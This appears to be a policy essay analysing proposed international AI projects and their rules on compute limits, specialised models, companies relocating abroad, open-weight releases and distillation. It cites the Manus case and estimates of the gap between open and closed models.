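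Biological models have become broader since then. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of many biological molecules, and xTrimoPGLM, a large model that does well on a range of biological tasks. Researchers already use such tools in vaccine development and cancer therapy.

The model that CERN and Mistral announced in October 2026 would do something similar for particle physics. When protons collide in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, detectors record electrical signals, and a chain of specialised algorithms works out which particles produced them. CERN wants a single "Large Physics Model" to learn the whole chain, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. It has a practical reason to improve on these algorithms, because it expects ten times as many collisions after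 an upgrade around 2030. The two sides have given no timeline, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026).

CERN calls its model the first foundation model for collider physics. Developers train a foundation model once on a large, varied dataset and then adapt it to many tasks. The claim to be first is questionable. *Pretrained Event Classification Model for High Energy Physics Analysis* (2024) describes a model trained on 120 million simulated collisions and then adapted to seven tasks, and calls it the first prototype. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026) describes EveNet, which was trained on 500 million and then rediscovered a known particle in real data. However, both models start from particles and other objects that earlier software has already identified, whereas CERN wants its model to identify them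 too.

Would Mistral need permission to train it? A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. Suppose the model has a billion weights and sees 5 billion collisions of 1,000 tokens each. The run would then take

6 × 10^9 × (5 × 10^9 × 1,000) = 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Intelsat for AGI and MAGIC would permit this run. The MIRI draft would require prior approval, because physics isn't among the named carveouts and the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP. These sizes are guesses, but they suggest an ambitious scientific model could easily fall in the band that inspectors monitor.

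### Biological design tools

A narrow, passive and small model can still be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) singles out AI that helps to optimise biological sequences or helps dangerous ones evade screening. A compute limit would miss such a model. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on human supervision, but that doesn't help if the supervisor wants to cause harm. They concede that misuse of smaller models is a real risk.

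Aguirre's three-part test would also put an expert virology model in a low tier, since it is strong only in intelligence. He notes the problem in a footnote and says such a model should probably go in a higher tier. This is sensible, but it means officials have to look at a model's subject as well as the three properties.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes one way to regulate biological AI tools. Officials would identify the riskiest ones, require an assessment of each, and possibly limit unrestricted access to researchers with relevant expertise. A company developing vaccines could continue its work, but it might not be able to publish its model or sell it to everyone.

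There are several reasons to doubt the case for stricter limits on biological models. How much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill, access to a laboratory and the screening of DNA orders, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The same models speed up work on vaccines, antitoxins and disease monitoring, so a broad ban would weaken defences too. It is also unclear whether anyone can verify what a biological model can do, because digital files are far harder to account for than uranium.

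A joint project with a monopoly on general models would not remove the danger from small domain-specific models, which many university groups could train.

### Coding models

Even a model that learns mainly from code and only writes software can help people build AI, because AI is built with software. Someone could use the same model to fix a hospital's booking system and to search for better training algorithms.

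The MIRI draft would probably let a company build the booking tool and forbid the algorithm search. Checking compliance depends partly on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so governments can interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. A good enough coding model would let many more people do this research, which would make the ban harder to enforce even if the model's developer obeyed every rule.

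The Intelsat for AGI draft would test models for the ability to automate AI research only if they were trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, so a coding model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not be tested. Exempting coding models just because they specialise in one subject would be unwise. Officials could test all strong coding models for this ability, regardless of training compute. Excluded companies would not welcome this, since coding tools are one of the most obvious products for them to specialise in.

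Models that design AI chips could be as narrow as AlphaFold, but the MIRI draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so the applied research it encourages wouldn't include these models.

### A specialist built on a general model

The cheapest way to make a domain-specific model is to fine-tune a general one. Suppose a company starts with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, and uses another 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune it on tax law. The rules differ on how to classify the resulting model.

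| Rule | What it counts | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The new training only, 10^21 FLOP | No report needed |
| EU guidelines | The new training as a share of the original, here 1/20,000 | Not treated as the provider of a new model |
| Aguirre | Both together, just over 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Must report to a regulator |

The European threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Regulators presume that a modification using less compute than that hasn't changed the model enough to make the company responsible for it as a provider.

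Aguirre seems right about the danger. The tax model can probably still write code and answer questions about chemistry, because a little extra training rarely removes abilities a model already has. If officials classified models by their product labels, any company could escape the rules on general models by choosing a narrow label. But Aguirre's count would also put a small firm with a modest tax product under a duty meant for frontier developers. A fairer rule might put most duties on whoever trained the original model, and treat the fine-tuned version as general unless tests showed otherwise.

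Aguirre expects hybrids like this to become common. He suggests that a developer under a compute cap might use half its allowance for general training and half for a narrow range of tasks. The resulting model could be better than any human in its specialty and nearly as good as a human at everything else. It would be a valuable product, but it would be hard to call it narrow.

### Specialists against a strong general model

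Developers of specialized models may not be safe from a joint project's monopoly just because nobody wants to ban their work. Aguirre predicts that compute limits would push companies to make smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized" and would leave plenty of room for start-ups, but he is describing a world in which nobody builds AGI. He warns that if somebody did, it would "eat all of the startups". A joint project's purpose is to build AGI, so his optimism doesn't carry over to companies competing with it.

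Specialised models have already lost ground to general ones on text-based work. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on data that was about half financial documents. Within months GPT-4 beat it on several tests of financial language without any special training. The same year, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions through better prompting alone, while Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5%. These results are old, and a good exam score doesn't guarantee a good medical product. But general models have improved enormously since then, so a company whose only advantage is extra training on public text looks very vulnerable.

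The important data on proteins and particle collisions are measurements and simulations, whereas general models learn mostly from text, images and code. Neither of the papers on collision models shows a general language model doing the same job. Under CERN's plan, one broad physics model would replace many narrow algorithms, which is a milder version of the competition from general models. Makers of single-purpose tools may lose to a broader specialist model long before a general model can do the same work.

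A general model could also take the market indirectly, by designing and training specialist models. Even if it could never predict a protein's shape itself, it could write the code for a better AlphaFold at very low cost.

The project might deliberately enter these markets. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with narrow scientific systems, and expect its first products to be breakthroughs such as an extension of AlphaFold. Members would share the results, which cost almost nothing to copy. A company selling protein predictions would have to compete with free results produced with far more compute. The company might still do well for a few years, because MAGIC would have to verify that each result is safe before releasing it.

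Specialising would also use few of an excluded frontier company's chips. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could in theory do the arithmetic needed to train AlphaFold in a few seconds, although no real training run could be split across so many chips. Running models for customers would use more of the capacity, but few scientific fields have nearly as many potential users as ChatGPT. A company that moved into biology would probably need to sell most of its chips and keep only a small part of its staff.

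The specialists with the best chances own something the project can't easily copy, such as private measurements, a laboratory or a regulator's approval for a medical device. CERN has about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of collision data and the machine that produces more. Mistral brings skill in training large models and has added physics expertise by buying the start-up Emmi AI, as Constantin reported. If the project offered CERN a better model, CERN could switch and keep its data, but Mistral would lose the work.

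## Moving to a country outside the agreement

A company that specialised in one field would have to give up frontier training. If it refused, it could try to continue that training in a country that hadn't joined the joint project. Relocation means moving enough of the company abroad to do the training there with the host government's permission. Changing its registered address wouldn't be enough, because member countries could still enforce their laws against any staff and data centres left on their territory.

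### What can move

The legal seat is the easiest part of a developer to move. Lawyers can set up a holding company abroad and transfer the shares and patents to it. The weights and the training code fit on a few hard drives.

People are harder to move, but a company wouldn't need to move many of them. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. Scher and colleagues also cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab in 2025 and said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. But if half of a company's best researchers refused to go, the rest might struggle for a year or more.

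Member governments could make it illegal to move even the things that are easy to take abroad. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export that needs a licence. If the United States put frontier training methods under such controls, a company that moved would need a licence to teach them to its new foreign colleagues. Officials would have trouble detecting a copied hard drive, but they could prosecute the people who took it if those people returned.

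Chips, data centres, electricity supplies and cloud contracts mostly have to stay behind. So do many customers, if member governments stop them from buying.

### Finding the chips

A Californian company might want to train a model with slightly more than the 10^27 FLOP limit in the Intelsat for AGI draft. At the speeds used earlier, this would take 300,000 H100s about 100 days. The chips would cost about $9.3 billion at 2025 prices and draw well over 300 megawatts.

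A company that moved might not be able to take its chips with it, because the United States could refuse an export licence for them. It would then have to buy or rent others, and nearly everything it needs comes from a few countries.

| Input | Main suppliers | Is the country a founding member of Intelsat for AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Yes |
| Chip production | TSMC (Taiwan) | No |
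| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Yes |
| Machines that print the chips | ASML (Netherlands), with German optics | Yes |
| Chipmaking chemicals and other equipment | Mainly Japan and the United States | Yes |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | Yes |
| Land and electricity | The host country | No |

This gives the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany what Forethought calls "hard power" over AI. Each could require a licence for every sale and refuse one if the goods would end up with the relocated company. American cloud companies have data centres all over the world, but the US government could order them to refuse the company service at all of them.

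Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, is the obvious gap in the agreement. Members would still have some control over its chip production, since TSMC can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines and mostly makes them to American designs. Scher and colleagues suggest a better arrangement, modelled on Taiwan's relationship to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it accepts the treaty's principles and allows international inspections under an agreement with the United States.

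Developers could also get around the controls by renting chips in another country. The MIRI draft's ban on assisting prohibited research would cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have to stop their part of it. A cloud business in a country outside the agreement would not be bound by these rules.

Export controls also do nothing about chips already abroad. Suppose the host country had 300,000 chips when the agreement started and could never buy another. If the project's training runs started out the same size as the company's and grew fivefold a year, they would be 25 times as large after two years. The company would fall far behind, although better algorithms would keep improving its models.

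Chip controls might be enough if the project's goal is only to stay well ahead of developers who move to countries outside the agreement, but they are not enough for Scher and colleagues, who want nobody to build superintelligence anywhere.

A low training limit is much easier to evade by moving abroad. About 100 chips, costing around $3 million, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in four months, and almost any country could power them. A company that wanted to exceed a limit of 10^27 would need a host country with a very large data centre.

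### Losing customers

The nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI produce a little over 40% of the world's economic output. If they closed their markets to the relocated company, it would lose most of its best-paying customers. Some people would still find ways to use its products, but a bank or a hospital wouldn't sign a contract with a banned supplier.

Moving its legal seat to another country probably wouldn't restore a developer's access. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, describes two Chinese companies that tried moving to Singapore. TikTok set up its international headquarters there while it was fighting the threat of an American ban, but still had to deal with a ban. Shein, a clothing retailer, became a Singaporean company before a planned New York share listing, which still hadn't happened by April 2026.

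Without those customers, the company would need another source of money for training runs that cost billions, most likely the host government. The company might then become a state-controlled project itself, like the one it left.

### What the host would gain and lose

A host government might want the company because the country would gain a frontier model that the joint project couldn't switch off, along with investment and highly skilled immigrants. It might also want the company as something to bargain with. Forethought suggests that democracies unhappy with an American project could threaten to build their own, an "Airbus for AGI", to get better terms. A country that took in an excluded company could make that threat much sooner. This is a risk for the company, because the host might later agree to shut it down in return for membership in the joint project.

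To discourage hosts, Intelsat for AGI relies on the benefits of good standing, which a host could lose. The share of profits is a weak incentive for a small country. If 150 countries with 5 billion people between them qualified, a host with 10 million people would receive

5% ÷ 150 + 5% × (10 million ÷ 5 billion) ≈ 0.043% of the profits.

If the project earned $1 trillion a year, this would be about $430 million. A rich state might be willing to give that up to have its own frontier developer.

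The other losses are more serious. A host country excluded from AI-related trade could eventually be excluded from most trade, if companies everywhere used AI to make their products. The host would also lose the project's promise to respect its sovereignty, which would be frightening if the project were close to building superintelligence.

These penalties might arrive too late. In Forethought's draft, stripping a country of its good standing is a major decision, so the United States might need nearly every other founder to agree. A host country with an ally among the founders might delay the vote until a 100-day training run had finished. It could also argue that a private company's run didn't count, since the draft is unclear on this point.

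The MIRI draft is harsher. Countries that stay out would be denied all AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, whether or not they had taken in a foreign company. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence development in countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues describe these efforts as a series of steps, starting with export controls backed by anti-smuggling work. If those fail, members would use diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. Sanctions could freeze the company's foreign bank accounts and stop suppliers from dealing with it, while visa bans could keep its staff from travelling to member countries. If the company's AI work continued, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. They compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.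 These means could presumably include cyberattacks and, in the worst case, military strikes on data centres.

Disruption is the least convincing threat against most host countries. Bombing a data centre in a friendly country because of what someone might train there would be an extraordinary step, and members would probably disagree about whether the danger justified it. The threat is more believable if governments really think superintelligence could kill everyone, which is the MIRI draft's underlying assumption.

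### Manus

No frontier developer has yet left a country to escape a ban on frontier training. The closest recent case is Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Butterfly Effect started in China in 2022. In mid-2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

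Gordon suggests that Manus may have moved because American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies. US officials were reportedly looking into a Manus funding round that included a Silicon Valley firm. Gordon also suggests that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to buy advanced Nvidia chips.

In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion and said the start-up would close its remaining operations in China. Ten days later the Chinese commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal. In March 2026 the state planning agency called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where both were based, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China,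 FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) reports that they could still travel within the country.

On 27 April the planning agency banned the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Chambers points out in *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* that the public-facing seller was Singaporean and the buyer was American, so on paper the deal took place outside China. Beijing claimed authority over it anyway, through a national security review of foreign investment rather than export controls or competition law. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules dating from 2021.

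The order worked, though it took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had blocked Manus from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. That month the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, citing the Financial Times, reported that China planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore (*中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*).

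In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese company Tencent, and it was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Its annual revenue had reportedly grown from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million in June.

Beijing intervened when the American company Meta bought Manus, though it had never forced the start-up to move back from Singapore. Its strongest leverage was over the two founders, who were in China. If they had stayed in Singapore, officials would have had to rely more on pressuring Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A relocated company would therefore be much safer if its leaders never returned to their home country and its new owners did no business there.

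The case is weak evidence about frontier developers, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models and had no huge training cluster to replace. The Chinese government also used a power that democracies might not want to copy. China has since made that power more explicit in rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. It can now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Members of a joint project would have to decide separately how far to restrict their own researchers.

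### When a threat to leave is credible

Countries already under heavy sanctions, such as Russia or Iran, would have the least to lose by hosting an excluded company. But they have few advanced chips, and most researchers wouldn't want to live there. Rich countries that researchers would want to move to usually depend on trade with the project's members. A threat to move is most credible when the host already has the chips, can pay for training itself and doesn't expect members to punish it severely.

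If governments negotiated in public for a year, a company could legally spend that year building a data centre abroad. Members would do better to agree on export controls before announcing the ban. Even then, new founders might avoid members' territory from the beginning, as Gordon expects some Chinese founders to do after Manus. Members would have less leverage over a company that had never had staff or assets in their territory.

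A Gulf state outside the agreement would be a very plausible host for an American company. The Gulf has money and cheap energy, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would help build a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, enough to power several hundred thousand H100s. The United States could stop sending replacement chips and order American operators to leave, but it couldn't easily recover the chips already there. The company might train one or two more generations of frontier models on them before falling well behind.

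A developer that moves to a country outside the agreement could still close much of the project's lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A team that brought its own weights and code could catch up faster.

If China stayed outside, its own developers wouldn't need to move, and the project would face a rival only months behind. Few American companies would move to China, where they would have to accept close state control and where the founders of Manus were barred from leaving. China would matter more to relocating companies as a supplier. It could sell chips and models to a Gulf host, which would reduce the harm of being excluded from trade with members, though Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Disrupting data centres in China would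 risk war between nuclear powers.

If China joined, most of these options would disappear. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. A Gulf government would then have nowhere outside the agreement to buy large numbers of advanced chips, and would probably gain more from joining than from sheltering one company. Under Intelsat for AGI, it could buy voting shares. Offering it those shares before the ban began would be much easier for the founders than trying to close a data centre in Abu Dhabi afterwards.

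## Open-weight models built outside the project

A company that didn't want to move abroad could still put its model beyond the project's control by publishing the weights. It wouldn't need a foreign government to host it or a new data centre, and within days people in many countries, including the project's members, would have copies.

### What a release gives away

Open source is a stricter term than open weights because the developer also has to publish the training data and code, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none published the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. So outsiders can't easily check what went into these models.

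Open-weight models come with licences. DeepSeek's licence lets people do almost anything with its weights, while a company that sells access to Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, needs a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these terms.

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have had over an API. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that this includes the chance to improve the safeguards later. The Next Web reported that Anthropic could switch off two models worldwide after the June 2026 order, but no company could do that with weights that others had already downloaded.

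A later ban would still have some effect, because big models need a lot of hardware. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 of them, two more than the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. But the limit is based on arithmetic speed, so sixteen H200s, which are as fast as H100s but hold 141 gigabytes each, could fit the model without exceeding it.

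Governments could also pressure companies that host open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation blocked the idea. Such a rule would probably deter a bank from running these models, but not a criminal gang with its own servers.

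### Why a company would publish

A company earns little directly from a model that anyone can copy, so publishing one mostly suits companies that make their money elsewhere. Lambert lists big companies that want to "commoditize their complements" among the supporters of open models. A complement is something customers need alongside a product, and the product sells better when its complement gets cheaper. Nvidia and Microsoft, which led a July 2026 letter in favour of open models according to Fortune (2026), both sell the computing that such models run on. Meta sells advertising and could afford to give a model away. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away what their investors had paid for, and what the project might otherwise have bought.

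Publishing a model's weights doesn't always deter investors. Z.ai, a Beijing company that publishes its main models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but was worth about $65 billion by July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

A company that releases an open model also gains users, who can become political allies. Mozilla found that DeepSeek took the lead in weekly requests in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and that eight of the ten models with the most traffic there had open weights. OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, since most people who use Claude go elsewhere. When American officials were weighing restrictions on Chinese models that summer, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to object. Suhail Doshi, who runs one such company, predicted "hundreds of companies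 that instantly die", according to the think tank CEPA. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) urged Britain not to copy any American restrictions. An excluded company with a popular open model could expect similar support inside the project's member countries.

A good free model would also limit the project's prices. In the earlier example, people paid 9 for a task done with the project's model and 6 for one done with an old open model, so an app maker would pay up to 5 for access. Suppose an excluded company published a model good enough for people to pay 8. The app maker could then earn 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 without the project, and would buy access only if

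9 − a − 2 ≥ 4, so a ≤ 3.

The project spent 3 per task running its model in the price-squeeze example, so it would have nothing left to pay for training.

A company that expected a ban would have another reason to publish its best model while it still could. Once the weights were public, sealing the company's checkpoints would achieve very little, so officials would have to forbid publication no later than the day they announced the project. Even an unspoken threat to publish could help a company get better terms.

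### The releases of 2026

Chinese developers published most of the strongest open models of 2026.

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Meta | United States |
| October | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France |
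| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |
| December | Ergo | Amazon | United States |

Kimi K3 caused the most alarm in Washington. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of website coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion weights and runs on a single chip. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights. Mistral trained it for three extra weeks before release to improve its coding and cyber defence, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

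The supply of strong open models depends on decisions at perhaps half a dozen companies, and companies often change their minds about openness. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of it in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer with another essay and promised the weights of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026).

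### How far behind they are

Published estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about two to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent estimate.

| Source | Date | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months, 7 index points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, 8 index points |
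| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI gave each model a single score based on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open model available and the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This generous test gave a gap of four months. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher gave a gap of six months, so the choice of test changes the estimate by more than the one-month rise since October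 2025.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. They took four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

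CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three public maths tests, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The maths comparison is weak because both models got nearly everything right.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so on AISI's tests the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has widened again.

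The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka counts back from the present, and no better open model had appeared by 3 December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days behind on that date. A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to struggle most in specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is more private.

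### Keeping pace with a tenth of the compute

These gaps are surprisingly small given how little compute the followers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers three ways to make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

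Developers outside the project are unlikely to succeed for long by inventing faster than the leaders. A chip shortage pushes developers to take risks on efficient designs, as DeepSeek has. But experiments also need chips, and some methods help more as training runs grow. The richest companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

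Copying methods helps more, because the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Even a follower that learned the method on release day would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

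Training on leading models' outputs probably helps followers the most, though Epoch AI doubts that it covers a tenfold gap by itself. Followers also train on environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Lambert reports that leading American companies pay enormous sums for these environments and that other companies, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

A rough calculation shows how much all this is worth. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its value, effective compute grows 15-fold. A follower with a tenth of the compute and no other help would then be

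ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months behind.

A four-month gap corresponds to only 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5 times less effective compute, so the followers would be making up a factor of about four. This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that they close the gap "several times". But if the true gap is nine months, as private benchmarks suggest, they would be making up a factor of only 1.3.

Followers would fall behind if the compute gap grew well beyond tenfold. Epoch AI thinks the gap could grow that much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the large data centres that American companies are building. Followers would also fall behind if the leaders used their own AI to speed up research and had far more chips to run it on.

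### What the project would change

If the project stopped publishing research and selling access to its models, outsiders would lose much of what they now get from the frontier. In the calculation above, losing the whole factor of four would widen their gap from four months to about ten. The real effect might be smaller, because the leading companies already publish little about their methods. Just knowing that something works also gives others a reason to try it, and to prevent that the project would have to hide its results as well as its methods.

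A training limit of 10^27 FLOP would have little effect at first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10^25, a hundredth of that. If its training compute grew fivefold a year, DeepSeek would take nearly three years to reach the limit, or less if the models released since April are much larger. A limit of 10^24 would immediately stop runs as large as V4-Pro's, but it wouldn't affect weights already published.

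If the project paused, the gap would probably shrink. The figures in the table show how long ago closed models could do what open ones can do now. Nobody has directly measured how long outsiders would need to reach the project's present level, which is what matters in a pause. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

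If the project paused for six months, followers could keep copying known methods and might catch up. Pulling ahead would be harder, because they would have nobody left to copy and would still have fewer chips. The project should therefore worry more about losing its lead during a pause than about falling far behind.

Today's gap is between the leading companies and open-weight developers with far less compute. A leading company excluded from the project could narrow it much faster than those developers could. If the project left out OpenAI and OpenAI published its best model, the gap could immediately fall to almost nothing. It would widen again if OpenAI had to stop training.

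### Whether to restrict releases

The safety reason for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can undo a release or stop users from removing the model's safeguards. CAISI found that even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

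The risk may be worse in biology, where Anthropic worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. Anthropic wants safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but doesn't ask for a ban on open weights. The tests would need to cover the model with its refusals removed, since an attacker would use that version.

Supporters of open models answer that defenders need them too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. AISI notes that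 defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before open models catch up. A joint project with a longer lead could give them more time, but only if it gave them access to its models.

The other argument for open models is about power. In his August essay, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed companies of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Both men have interests of their own, and the July letter's signatories include many companies that would profit from cheap models. But the worry about power applies more strongly to a joint project than to today's market, where customers can at least choose between several closed suppliers.

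Even if they were several months behind, open models would check a monopoly by limiting its prices and giving customers a fallback if it cut them off. They would be a much weaker check on a project whose AI was rapidly improving itself, because a six-month gap might then be enormous and the project would also have most of the chips.

How dangerous an open model is depends on what it can do, however far ahead the project is. A model that can help make a virus is just as dangerous if the project's model is two years ahead. This favours allowing the release of models that test below a set level of danger, restricting those above it, and raising the level as defences improve. Such a rule would preserve most of the economic benefit of open models.

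The rule would work badly without China. Members could stop their own companies from publishing open-weight models, but their citizens could still download Chinese ones, which would then be the strongest available. The United States hasn't even tried to stop its own companies. Its voluntary framework for frontier models excludes open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

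## Distilling the project's models

An outside developer that couldn't afford a frontier training run, or wasn't allowed one, could still train its own model on answers from the project's model. This is called distillation: a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, and it may be one reason open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

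### How a student learns from a teacher

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2015, requires access to the teacher's probabilities. At each step, such as after the text "The capital of Australia is", a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

| Next token | Teacher's probability (p) | Student's probability (q) |
|---|---|---|
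| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which here measures how far apart the two columns are:

loss = Σ p × ln(p/q) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.40) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.37

The loss is zero only when the columns match. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so it gets a lot of information from every word.

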